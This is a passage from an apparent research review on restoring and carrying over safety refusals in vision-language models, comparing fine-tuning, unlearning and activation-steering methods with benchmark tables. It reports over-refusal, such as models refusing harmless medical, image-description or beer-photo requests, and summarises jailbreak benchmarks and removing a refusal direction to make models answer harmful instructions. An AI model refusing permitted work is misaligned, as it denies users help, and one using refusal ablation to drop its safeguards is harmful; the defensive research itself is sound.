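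The ablations show that no single one of these features is necessary, but they don't show that none of them matters. For example, when the researchers swapped the images, the written requests were still harmful. The scores are also too close to zero to show whether one version works better than another.

The wording of the replies affected helpfulness. With one-sentence refusals, the 7B model answered 70.8% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 77.2%, though the 13B model showed no such drop. Ding and colleagues' rewritten VLGuard replies had a larger effect, raising InternVL2.5-8B's share of proper responses in safe situations from 63% to 88%.

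Leaving out the 5,000 ordinary examples caused by far the largest change. Refusals then made up two thirds of the data, and the 7B model answered only about half of the safe prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the proportion of refusals matters more than their content.

### Teaching refusal with harmless questions

To test this, they built a training set with no harmful content. They took 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a collection of questions and answers about biomedical images, picked one question from each at random, and replaced its answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They then added 5,000 random examples from LLaVA's own data, with their normal answers. They trained with LoRA for three passes over the data, which took about two hours on four or eight GPUs.

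In the notation used earlier for safety fine-tuning, the loss is roughly

$$L(\theta) = -\beta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_{\text{med}}) + (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{answer}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2000}{7000} \approx 0.29$$

The only change is that a harmless medical question, x_med, replaces the harmful request. For these examples, the loss covers only the words of the refusal. It excludes the full stop and the end-of-reply token, so the model doesn't learn to stop there and usually goes on to give its own reason.

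| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | XSTest unsafe, refused | XSTest safe, answered | VizWiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 96.4 → 5.6 | 100.0 → 0.2 | 75.5 → 82.0 | 92.0 → 90.4 | 55.1 → 55.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 97.8 → 1.8 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 84.5 → 90.5 | 90.0 → 90.4 | 57.3 → 58.8 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.5 → 3.6 | 99.6 → 3.2 | 41.5 → 67.0 | 95.2 → 89.2 | 66.2 → 47.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 99.9 → 2.6 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 58.5 → 65.5 | 94.8 → 91.2 | 65.0 → 55.5 |

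*Before and after tuning on refused medical questions, in percent.*

The initial attack success rates are too high, because phrase matching counts even bland advice on politics or health as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues got lower rates from a version of Llama-Guard but kept phrase matching. Glass and Miron found that a widely used list of refusal phrases caught only 4.1% of the non-answers that human annotators marked. Phrase matching misses fewer non-answers after tuning, because the model has just learned a stock refusal phrase, so the low final rates are more trustworthy than the high initial ones.

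On MMInstruct, a set of ordinary image instructions, the recipe lowered the 7B model's compliance from 100% to 88.4% and the 13B model's to 85.9%. VLGuard tuning left both at about 99%. Wang and colleagues think the models learned to refuse requests to describe an image in general because LLaVA-Med contains many of them. Yi-VL and LLaVA-NeXT also lost accuracy on VizWiz, but VLGuard tuning had a similar effect on LLaVA-NeXT and a smaller one on Yi-VL. Some of that loss probably comes from using LLaVA-v1.5's ordinary data to tune models that had learned from other data.

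On plain text, the recipe restores fewer refusals than VLGuard does. The 7B model refused 82.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 96.5% after VLGuard tuning. But it answered 90.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 77.2% after VLGuard tuning.

### What a model blind to harm would do

The main argument for intact judgement is that the fine-tuned model's refusals were clearly not random. A model that could not recognise harm in images would have no way of telling which requests to refuse, so it would refuse all kinds at about the rate in its training data, 28.6%. It would then answer about 71% of the attacks, and its refusals of ordinary visual questions would cut LLaVA's accuracy from 70.1% to about 50% on ScienceQA's image questions and from 55.1% to about 39% on VizWiz. The real model answered 5.6% and 0.2% of the attacks, and scored 68.0% on ScienceQA's image questions and 55.9%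 on VizWiz.

But a model can be selective without recognising harm. Suppose that it notices only how much a request x resembles the medical questions rather than the ordinary ones. The refusal probability that best fits the training data is then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{med}}(x)}{\beta\, p_{\text{med}}(x) + (1-\beta)\, p_{\text{ord}}(x)}$$

where p_med(x) and p_ord(x) measure how typical x is of each source. If the two sources look the same, this equals β for every request, which is the blind model that Wang and colleagues rule out. If they look different, the model will refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, and its response to anything unfamiliar is hard to predict. FigStep's pictures of numbered lists resemble neither source. A habit of refusing unfamiliar image requests could therefore produce low attack success and good capability scores together,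 and it would also help explain the refusals on MMInstruct.

One of the paper's additional experiments suggests that the source of the refused questions matters. When the researchers took them from LLaVA's own data, so that both kinds of example looked alike, accuracy on ScienceQA dropped by around 15%. Attack success still fell as they added refusals, but it stayed higher than with medical questions. So part of the separation in the main experiment came from the difference between the two sources.

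The paper doesn't run the obvious check, which would be to show the model harmless lists in FigStep's format. XSTest comes closest, because its safe and unsafe prompts look alike. After tuning, the 7B model refused 13 more of the 200 unsafe prompts and 4 more of the 250 safe ones. Yi-VL refused 51 more unsafe prompts and 15 more safe ones. Most of the new refusals were of harmful prompts, which unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain. However, XSTest contains only text, and the dispute is about images.

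The models' reasons for refusing are weaker evidence. The 7B model responded to a picture captioned "chemical weapons" by explaining that making them is illegal, so it had evidently read the caption, and no refusal in its training data included a reason. But the 13B model also refused a question about a persistent headache and fever, partly on the grounds that the image was unsuitable for a public forum. The model seems able to produce a reason for any refusal once it has started refusing. The benchmark counts this refusal as a success because health advice is one of its scenarios, which gives an advantage to a model trained to refuse medical questions. That advantage can't explain the low rates in the other twelve scenarios.

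### Proportion or content?

Two experiments on LLaVA-v1.5-7B suggest that the content of refusals matters, not just their proportion in the training data. Both used mixed tuning, with refusals added to the full instruction-tuning data of about 665,000 examples.

| Refusals added | Share of the data | FigStep ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (Wang and colleagues) | 2% | 100.0 → 99.4 | 96.4 → 58.9 |
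| Medical questions (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | 100.0 → 99.8 | 96.4 → 60.1 |
| VLGuard (Zong and colleagues) | 0.3% | 90.4 → 0.0 | not tested |

Two per cent is about 13,000 refusals and 5% about 33,000, while VLGuard contains about 2,000. Even at 5%, with more than 16 times as many refusals as VLGuard, the medical questions had no visible effect on FigStep. On MM-SafetyBench, 5% did no better than 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals without safety content work only when they make up a large enough part of the data. Relevant content therefore greatly reduces the number of refusals a developer needs. Their finding that content hardly matters holds for short repairs in which more than a quarter of the examples are refusals, but not in general.

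Several differences in set-up could have contributed. The most likely, in my formula's terms, would be the sharp contrast between sources.

A long training run gives a model ample time to learn a narrow rule, to refuse questions about medical images, which does not apply to FigStep. VLGuard's refusals cover many subjects and share little except harm, so they don't teach such a narrow rule. The text in VLGuard's memes and advertisements may also have helped.

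VLGuard's refusals also give reasons and run to several sentences, while the medical ones are nine words long. If training averages the loss over words, short refusals that make up 2% of the examples may carry much less than 2% of the weight. The different starting rates, 90.4% and 100%, suggest that the prompts or scoring differed somewhat, but that is very unlikely to turn 0% into 99%. Neither team ran the comparison that would settle the question, which is to put equal numbers of medical and VLGuard refusals into the same training run.

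None of this shows that the model had forgotten what harm is. Just 2,000 examples among 665,000 restored refusals on a format missing from VLGuard, which suggests that the model already had some notion of harm to build on. The 2% run on MM-SafetyBench also suggests this, since the model answered 59% of requests and a blind model would have answered about 98%.

### Looking for the judgement inside the model

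A more direct approach is to look for the judgement in the model's internal activations. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for text models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations of eight chat models. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

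At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. This would be expected if the models still detect harm but detecting it leads less reliably to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports a similar split between detecting harm and refusing.

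The study's results also don't fully fit the idea of a compliance bias. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, but fine-tuning on school maths problems did so in only one model. Worked maths solutions contain no refusals either, so a lack of refusals can't be the whole cause. The training requests may also need to resemble the open-ended requests that people make of a chatbot, as many of LLaVA's do.

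A probe can show that a model contains information but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Part of the near-perfect separation came from differences between their sources of harmful and harmless requests. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker from the start and kept a median of 84% of their separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also leave open whether the surviving signal can be used to restore refusals.

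### Images shift the threshold, and perhaps the judgement

The evidence from images is less favourable to Wang and colleagues. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The probes separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy when a caption replaced the image, but about 65% with the image itself, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on the captioned versions classed about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

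This looks like damaged judgement rather than suppressed refusal. Zou and colleagues took their readings at the end of the input. Cao and colleagues also found a loss there, but in the text models the probes still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, so the position of the readings can't explain the whole difference. However, Zou and colleagues restored many refusals without training by removing the part of the image's effect that pushes activations towards the safe side. The backbone could therefore still refuse once its input looked harmful enough.

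Refusal rates can also help to separate judgement from willingness. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound risky. If a model refuses a share H of the harmful requests and F of the harmless ones, signal detection theory gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

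where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first number, d′, measures how well refusals separate the two sets. The second, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means more refusals of both kinds. Two of the models they tested came from the VLGuard project: LLaVA-v1.5-7B retrained without the flagged unsafe examples, and the version with VLGuard mixed in.

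| Model and input | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, text only | 20.9% | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Cleaned data, blank image | 4.8% | 29.3% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| VLGuard mixed in, text only | 56.8% | 87.2% | 0.96 | −0.65 |
| VLGuard mixed in, blank image | 71.9% | 95.4% | 1.10 | −1.13 |

Without VLGuard, the blank image halved the refusals of harmful requests and left the separation unchanged, as a compliance bias would. With VLGuard, the same image made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The separation was about the same in both models, so on this test VLGuard made the model more willing to refuse but no better at choosing what to refuse. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the model's judgement of harm, and a test with a blank image can't show whether a model recognises harm in a picture.

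Newer models have different biases. Across 22 configurations of 17 open models, the blank image made seven configurations looser and ten stricter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct refused 50.3% of the harmless requests as text and 77.6% with the image. Adding refusals to offset a supposed compliance bias would worsen over-refusal in a model like this.

The attacks that Wang and colleagues used also put readable words in the image, and refusals depend heavily on such words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed ten recent models harmful pictures and images of harmful text, each with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. All ten refused the text more often. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 61.7% of the text images and 10.4% of the pictures, while InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% and 57.8%. A near-zero score on FigStep therefore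 shows that a model again refuses harm it can read. The backbone learned its refusals from text, so it may have had little judgement to suppress where only the picture shows the harm.

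## The view that safety learned in text can be carried over to other modalities

If a multimodal model's backbone can still refuse harmful requests, a developer may be able to reuse its text safety training for other modalities. All inputs pass through the backbone, which has usually had far more safety training on text than anyone could provide with harmful images. Teaching it to apply those refusals to other inputs would take little or no harmful multimodal data, and developers would not have to build a new dataset for each new modality.

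Some methods train the backbone on text, or on artificial stand-ins for images. Others train the model to represent images more like text. A few leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations while the model answers. These last methods are not fine-tuning, but they most directly test whether safety learned in text applies to images.

### Unlearning harmful answers with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained only the backbones of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using LoRA and no images. The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and the ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Writing ℓ(x, y) for −log P_θ(y | x), the loss is

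$$L(\theta) = -0.5\,\ell(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{harm}}) + \ell(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{safe}})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The first term has a minus sign, so training makes the harmful answer less likely. The second is the refusal loss of ordinary safety fine-tuning. The third, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's replies to harmless questions have moved from those of the original model, P₀. Something has to hold the model in place, because the first term can keep falling without limit as harmful answers become less likely. The method is therefore a mixture of unlearning and refusal training. (Kumar and colleagues also trained on text alone, but taught the model to judge a request before answering it.)

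Chakraborty and colleagues think the first term makes the training generalise. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to open with a refusal, so an attack that gets past those opening words may draw out a full answer. The model trained by unlearning can still refuse after it has begun to answer. In one example, it started to answer a question about a picture of drug equipment and declined before the end of the sentence.

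| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful data | Text questions | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning | text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning | FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning | FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning | JailBreakV-28K | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

*Attack success rate in percent, judged by Llama Guard. Jailbreak in Pieces is a set of attacks with harmful images, and miniJailBreakV is a sample of JailBreakV-28K.*

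LLaVA-1.6 improved even more, from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images changed by no more than half a point for both models. However, LLaVA-1.5's score on held-out TruthfulQA questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31 after unlearning, as measured by a model that scores replies for human preference. The researchers did not test for over-refusal.

The researchers conclude that unlearning with multimodal data has no added benefit and takes about six times as long. The time comparison is sound because all the runs used the same type of graphics processor, but the safety comparison is less fair. Multimodal unlearning used only FigStep's 500 questions, all in one format, while the text data covered a much wider range of harms. On Jailbreak in Pieces, fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV-28K did about as well as textual unlearning, which the researchers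 attribute to its broader coverage. They did not try unlearning on JailBreakV-28K, which would have been the natural comparison. Their results show that broad text data can beat narrow image data, but they do not show that adding images has no benefit.

The miniJailBreakV result may also make text training look more effective than it is, because most of the full benchmark consists of text attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces is stronger evidence because some of its requests only ask how to make the objects in a picture. The unlearned models rarely gave harmful answers to this set.

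### Artificial embeddings in place of harmful images

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, were less confident in safety training on text alone, partly because in the VLSBench tests it had worked only when the text showed the harm. Their method, Synthetic Embedding augmented safety Alignment, also starts from a text dataset but moves the harmful part of each question out of the text.

Suppose that the dataset contains a question about hacking into government databases. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase and replaces it with "this activity". SEA then builds a set of vectors that the model takes for a picture of someone hacking. It starts with the encoder's output for a blank image and, with the whole model frozen, adjusts these vectors E to minimise

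$$L(E) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \mathrm{proj}(E)\big)$$

where proj is the projector. There are two questions xᵢ, each with a target answer yᵢ. One asks what activity the image shows, and the other asks about its style, which adds variety. The vectors don't have to correspond to any image that a person could recognise. For video the process starts from a blank clip, and for audio from silence. Lu and colleagues then trained the models to refuse the reworded question when it came with these vectors, using either ordinary fine-tuning or DPO.

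Making one embedding took an average of 24 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 12 for Qwen2-Audio-7B on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 3,000 examples take about 20 hours for LLaVA and 10 hours for Qwen2-Audio, though several cards can share the work. This takes more computation than a VLGuard repair but doesn't require finding or labeling images.

| Training data and method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | Qwen2-VL-7B, video | Qwen2-Audio-7B, audio |
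|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 41.7 | 52.7 | 20.2 |
| Text, fine-tuning | 13.3 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Generated media, fine-tuning | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| SEA, fine-tuning | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Text, DPO | 24.9 | 8.3 | 16.4 |
| Generated media, DPO | 22.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| SEA, DPO | 10.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

*Average attack success rate in percent over four kinds of request, one of them text only, judged by GPT-4o-mini. "Generated media" are images, videos or speech made by other AI models.*

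The main weakness of text training, which the averages obscure, is that it works much less well than SEA on some kinds of request. When an image combined a harmful picture with harmful words, LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 37.7% of requests after fine-tuning on text, compared with 2.7% after SEA. When only the key phrase of a request was spoken, text training lowered the audio model's rate of unsafe answers from 24.1% to 21.4%, and SEA lowered it to 1.7%. The size of the gain on video is uncertain because the paper gives two starting rates for the same model on generated videos, 20.2% and 64.4%.

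Fine-tuning also made LLaVA less capable. Its score on MME, a general test of image understanding, fell from 1,486 to 1,114 after SEA, 1,157 after training on text, and 1,304 after VLGuard. SEA with DPO kept the score at 1,463 but stopped fewer attacks. Lu and colleagues recommend DPO because it preserves more of the model's capability.

SEA's training questions start with a statement that the image shows an activity or product, then ask about it. Many questions in MM-SafetyBench have nearly the same form, but the main tests don't include questions in that form about harmless activities. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model learning to refuse questions worded this way.

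### Making images resemble text inside the model

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusals fail on images because an image's hidden states (its activations at each layer) differ too much from those of a text with the same meaning. The researchers collected 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then asked several models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful reply for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images. The language model it was built on avoided one for 86.4% of the same captions, so training on images had barely changed the refusals on text.

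To find where refusals start, Xu and colleagues looked for the layer at which the model begins to favour an apology. They applied the model's final output matrix to the hidden state at each layer j, which gives a provisional prediction P_j of the next word. The change from the layer before, for a word w, is

$$D_j(w) = \log \frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

They took the trigger to be the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. Across many harmful captions, these layers fell within a limited band in each model.

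Two interventions support this location. Hiding the harmful words from the model in this band of layers reduced text refusals more than hiding them in other layers. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the image's hidden states increased image refusals most when done in the same band. Images and their captions were also much less similar there than their similarity in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, would suggest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the trigger still works but that images reach it in a form it can't use. The second intervention can't fully establish this because it gives the model information from the harmful caption. It shows that the trigger works when an image is present, but not that the image's own hidden states contain enough information to activate it.

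Their remedy, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), trains the model to give an image hidden states like those of its caption. It adds this term to the usual loss for answering questions:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big[1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\big]\Big)$$

I_j, C_j and R_j are the average hidden states at layer j for the image, its caption and a related text retrieved from a large collection. The first part rewards similarity between image and caption. The second penalises the model when the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is.

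With a Mistral-7B backbone, TGA avoided harmful replies for 21.2% of the images, averaged over the seven kinds. LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same backbone, did so for 0.9%. On two tests of image understanding, POPE and SEED-Bench, TGA scored within 0.3 points of an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 built on Mistral. TGA carried over more than half of the backbone's safety, but that safety was weak to begin with, since the backbone alone avoided harmful replies for only 33.8% of the captions.

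The paper's comparison with Chakraborty and colleagues' method is misleading. The paper calls the method textual unlearning, but the version it uses, which averaged 13.5%, was trained on FigStep's images, so the comparison doesn't show whether TGA does better than unlearning with text. The test is also strange, because a model gets credit for safety when it declines to describe a photograph of a beer, which many users would call over-refusal.

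TGA also takes a lot of data and compute. Xu and colleagues trained on LLaVA's full data, about 1.2 million examples, using 64 V100 GPUs. They needed no harmful images, but TGA is a way to build a multimodal model from the start rather than repair an existing one.

### Refusal as a direction

Research on text models offers a simpler account of what there is to carry over. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The result is a refusal direction, r. With r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation h:

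$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat r\rangle\,\hat r$$

Chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then answered many of them. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

According to a later review in *Minionese* (2026), many directions can control refusal in the same model, and models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, as Cao and colleagues' probes also suggest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, but steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. For repairing refusals, the choice of direction may therefore matter less than how strongly to steer and on which inputs.

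### Undoing the shift that an image causes

Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), which Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, presented in 2025, doesn't use a refusal direction. It acts only at inference and tries to cancel the general effect of having an image in the input. If h is the activation for the real request, h_text the one for its text alone, and h_blank the one for the text with a meaningless image, the corrected activation is

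$$h^{*} = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

On VLSafe, a set of harmful text requests paired with harmless images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 61.5% of requests with the images and 1.9% without them. CMRM reduced the unsafe rate with images to 3.2% when it calculated a separate shift for each request, which takes extra passes through the model, and to 5.4% when it used one shift for the whole dataset. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about two points. The correction had to cover nearly every layer, since the unsafe rate was still 16.9% when only layers 5 to 24 were corrected.

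These results show that an image can interfere with refusals of harmful text and that removing the interference restores the refusals. VLSafe's images are all harmless, so the results don't cover cases where the harm is in the image.

### MARS: steering with a direction taken from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested pictures directly. Its method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), also acts only at inference.

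To extract a direction, they gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the input. The direction d is the average activation for refused instructions, μ_ref, minus the average for answered ones, μ_acc, and d̂ is d scaled to length 1.

The simplest way to use it is to amplify whatever part of an activation already lies along d̂:

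$$h' = h + \alpha\,\langle h, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$$

D'Incà and colleagues tried this on ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, by asking three models for captions. When steered at most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a direction found in text does help distinguish the two. But the models also refused many safe images. Steering Gemma3-4B at one layer made it refuse 96.4% of them.

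This happened because activations for images had a large component along d̂ whether or not the images were safe, and amplifying it pushed them all towards refusal. Zou and colleagues found that images push activations towards the safe side, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used different models and a different baseline. They compared an image with a text version of the same request, while the component here is measured from zero. Without steering, Gemma3 refused only 18.2% of the unsafe images, so a large component isn't enough by itself to make a model refuse.

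MARS therefore re-centres the activations before steering. It runs randomly coloured images through the model and subtracts their average activation, μ_neu:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

The coloured images have no meaningful content, so their average captures what any image adds. After the subtraction, unsafe images moved towards the text instructions the model refused, and safe images moved towards those it answered. The main experiments used 128 coloured images, but eight gave similar results.

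The next step decides whether to push the activation, and how far:

$$s = \max\big(0, \langle h_c, \hat d\rangle\big)\,\hat d, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\rho}{\|s\| + \epsilon}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

$$\rho = \min\big(\|h_c - \mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\ \|h_c - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|\big)$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the two text averages are re-centred as well. If the image falls on the safe side, s is zero and nothing changes. If it falls on the refusal side, the push is almost exactly ρ long, where ρ is the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. The size of the component cancels out, so an image just over the line is pushed as far as one well beyond it. The limit ρ is meant to keep the activation within the region that the text examples cover. MARS steers only while the model produces the first token of its reply, because the opening largely determines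 whether the reply is a refusal.

MARS chooses the layer last, by scoring each one on a fresh set of harmful and harmless text instructions. A layer scores well if the fresh set gives nearly the same direction, if distance to the two averages correctly sorts the instructions into harmful and harmless, and if the harmless ones lie well on the safe side. MARS puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them and picks the layer with the highest total. The selected layers were between 22 and 26 in the five models, and the selection used no harmful images.

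| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | HADES refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
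| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

*Before and after MARS, in percent, with refusals counted by phrase matching. The first two columns are from ViSU. HADES pairs harmful images that contain words with a neutral question. MMMU is a test of university-level questions with images.*

The ViSU results matter most here because a request for a caption contains no harmful text. With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of the unsafe images and 2.2% of the safe ones. This suggests that the backbone can detect harm in pictures, which Li and colleagues' comparison of pictures with images of text had left uncertain. That ability is incomplete, however, since Gemma3 still captioned more than half of the unsafe images and InternVL3.5 refused few unsafe videos.

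MARS had little effect on MMMU accuracy in four of the models, but Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its score, which D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of ViSU's safe images, so a low refusal rate on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee that a model will still answer difficult questions about diagrams and charts.

Removing parts of MARS showed that it needs both re-centring and layer choice. Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. When the team steered every layer instead of one, Gemma3 refused only 0.8% of the unsafe images, and InternVL3.5's accuracy on a harder version of MMMU fell from 36.5% to 18.0%. Also allowing pushes towards the safe side hardly changed refusals, but it lowered accuracy on that test by up to about two points.

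The method also helped a model with weak text refusals. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions that D'Incà and colleagues used to find its direction. MARS still raised its refusals by about 28 points on ViSU and 32 on HADES. (SARSteer applies a similar idea to audio.)

MARS adds almost no computation per answer, but because it is a step in the software that runs the model, anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

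### Training the correction into the weights

The method in *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by training the correction into the model with LoRA. It does use harmful multimodal examples, but few, since its training set is only 200 image-text pairs from MM-SafetyBench.

MMAligner also finds a refusal direction from text. It then pushes each of 20 harmless requests along that direction until the model refuses. The median distance is the refusal boundary, which MMAligner estimates separately for text and for requests with images. Pushing harmless image requests by this distance made four models refuse 68% to 92% of them. Pushing them equally far in the opposite direction, or in an unrelated one, caused refusals in at most 18% of cases. So the direction learned from text still controls refusal when an image is present.

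Harmful requests often failed to reach the boundary when they came with an image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.6% of harmful text requests were past it, compared with 42.6% of the same requests with images. The difference isn't explained by models misunderstanding the requests, because when they answered a harmful image request, GPT-5.4-mini judged that 83% to 98% of the replies at least partly addressed it.

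If δ is how far a harmful request lies past the boundary (negative if it falls short), the safety part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = 0.5\,\log\big(1 + e^{-\delta}\big) + 0.05\,\max(0, \delta)^2$$

The first term moves the activations of harmful requests across the boundary, and the second stops them from going much further, because overshooting could garble the reply. A separate loss keeps the activations of harmless requests close to where they were.

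In all four models, the refusal rate on held-out questions from MM-SafetyBench rose to at least 99%, from between 25% and 61%. It was just as high on VLGuard's test set, which was not used in training. Scores on two general image benchmarks, MMBench and MMStar, fell by only 1.1% and 1.6% on average. However, the judge also counted a warning, a change of subject or a bare description of the image as a refusal. The main results also include no test of over-refusal, such as MOSSBench.

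Zhang and colleagues also retested CMRM and three other methods that adjust activations at inference, including the one by Zou and colleagues. CMRM's refusal rate averaged 62% on MM-SafetyBench, and all four methods cut MMBench scores by 21% to 32%. In CMRM's original tests, ScienceQA scores fell by only about two points, so how much CMRM lowers scores seems to depend heavily on the model and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did not include MARS in the comparison.

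Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to harm that someone could also express in words. For harm that exists only in visual form, the backbone may not have learned any refusal that could carry over, and a developer would probably still need images to teach it to refuse.

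## The view that fine-tuned refusals rest on surface cues

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, argue that ordinary safety fine-tuning often ties refusals to incidental wording in the training set rather than to the harmfulness of the request. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on requests worded like its training data, yet answer the same requests when someone rephrases them. They recommend unlearning instead, because it doesn't use refusals as training targets.

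The experiments in *Safety Mirage* used LLaVA-v1.5, so the results apply most directly to repairs of 2023–24 models. The figures below come from the paper's revised version, which appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### Finding the cues in the training data

A spurious correlation is a strong association in the training data between the correct output and a feature that isn't the reason the output is correct. An image classifier, for example, may learn to recognise an object by the background that usually appears behind it. In a request, words such as "crime" carry the meaning, while the opening word can often change without altering what the user wants. An opening word w is a spurious cue if, in the training data,

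$$P(\text{refusal} \mid w) \ \text{is far from}\ P(\text{refusal})$$

Using such a cue lowers the training loss whether or not the word has anything to do with harm.

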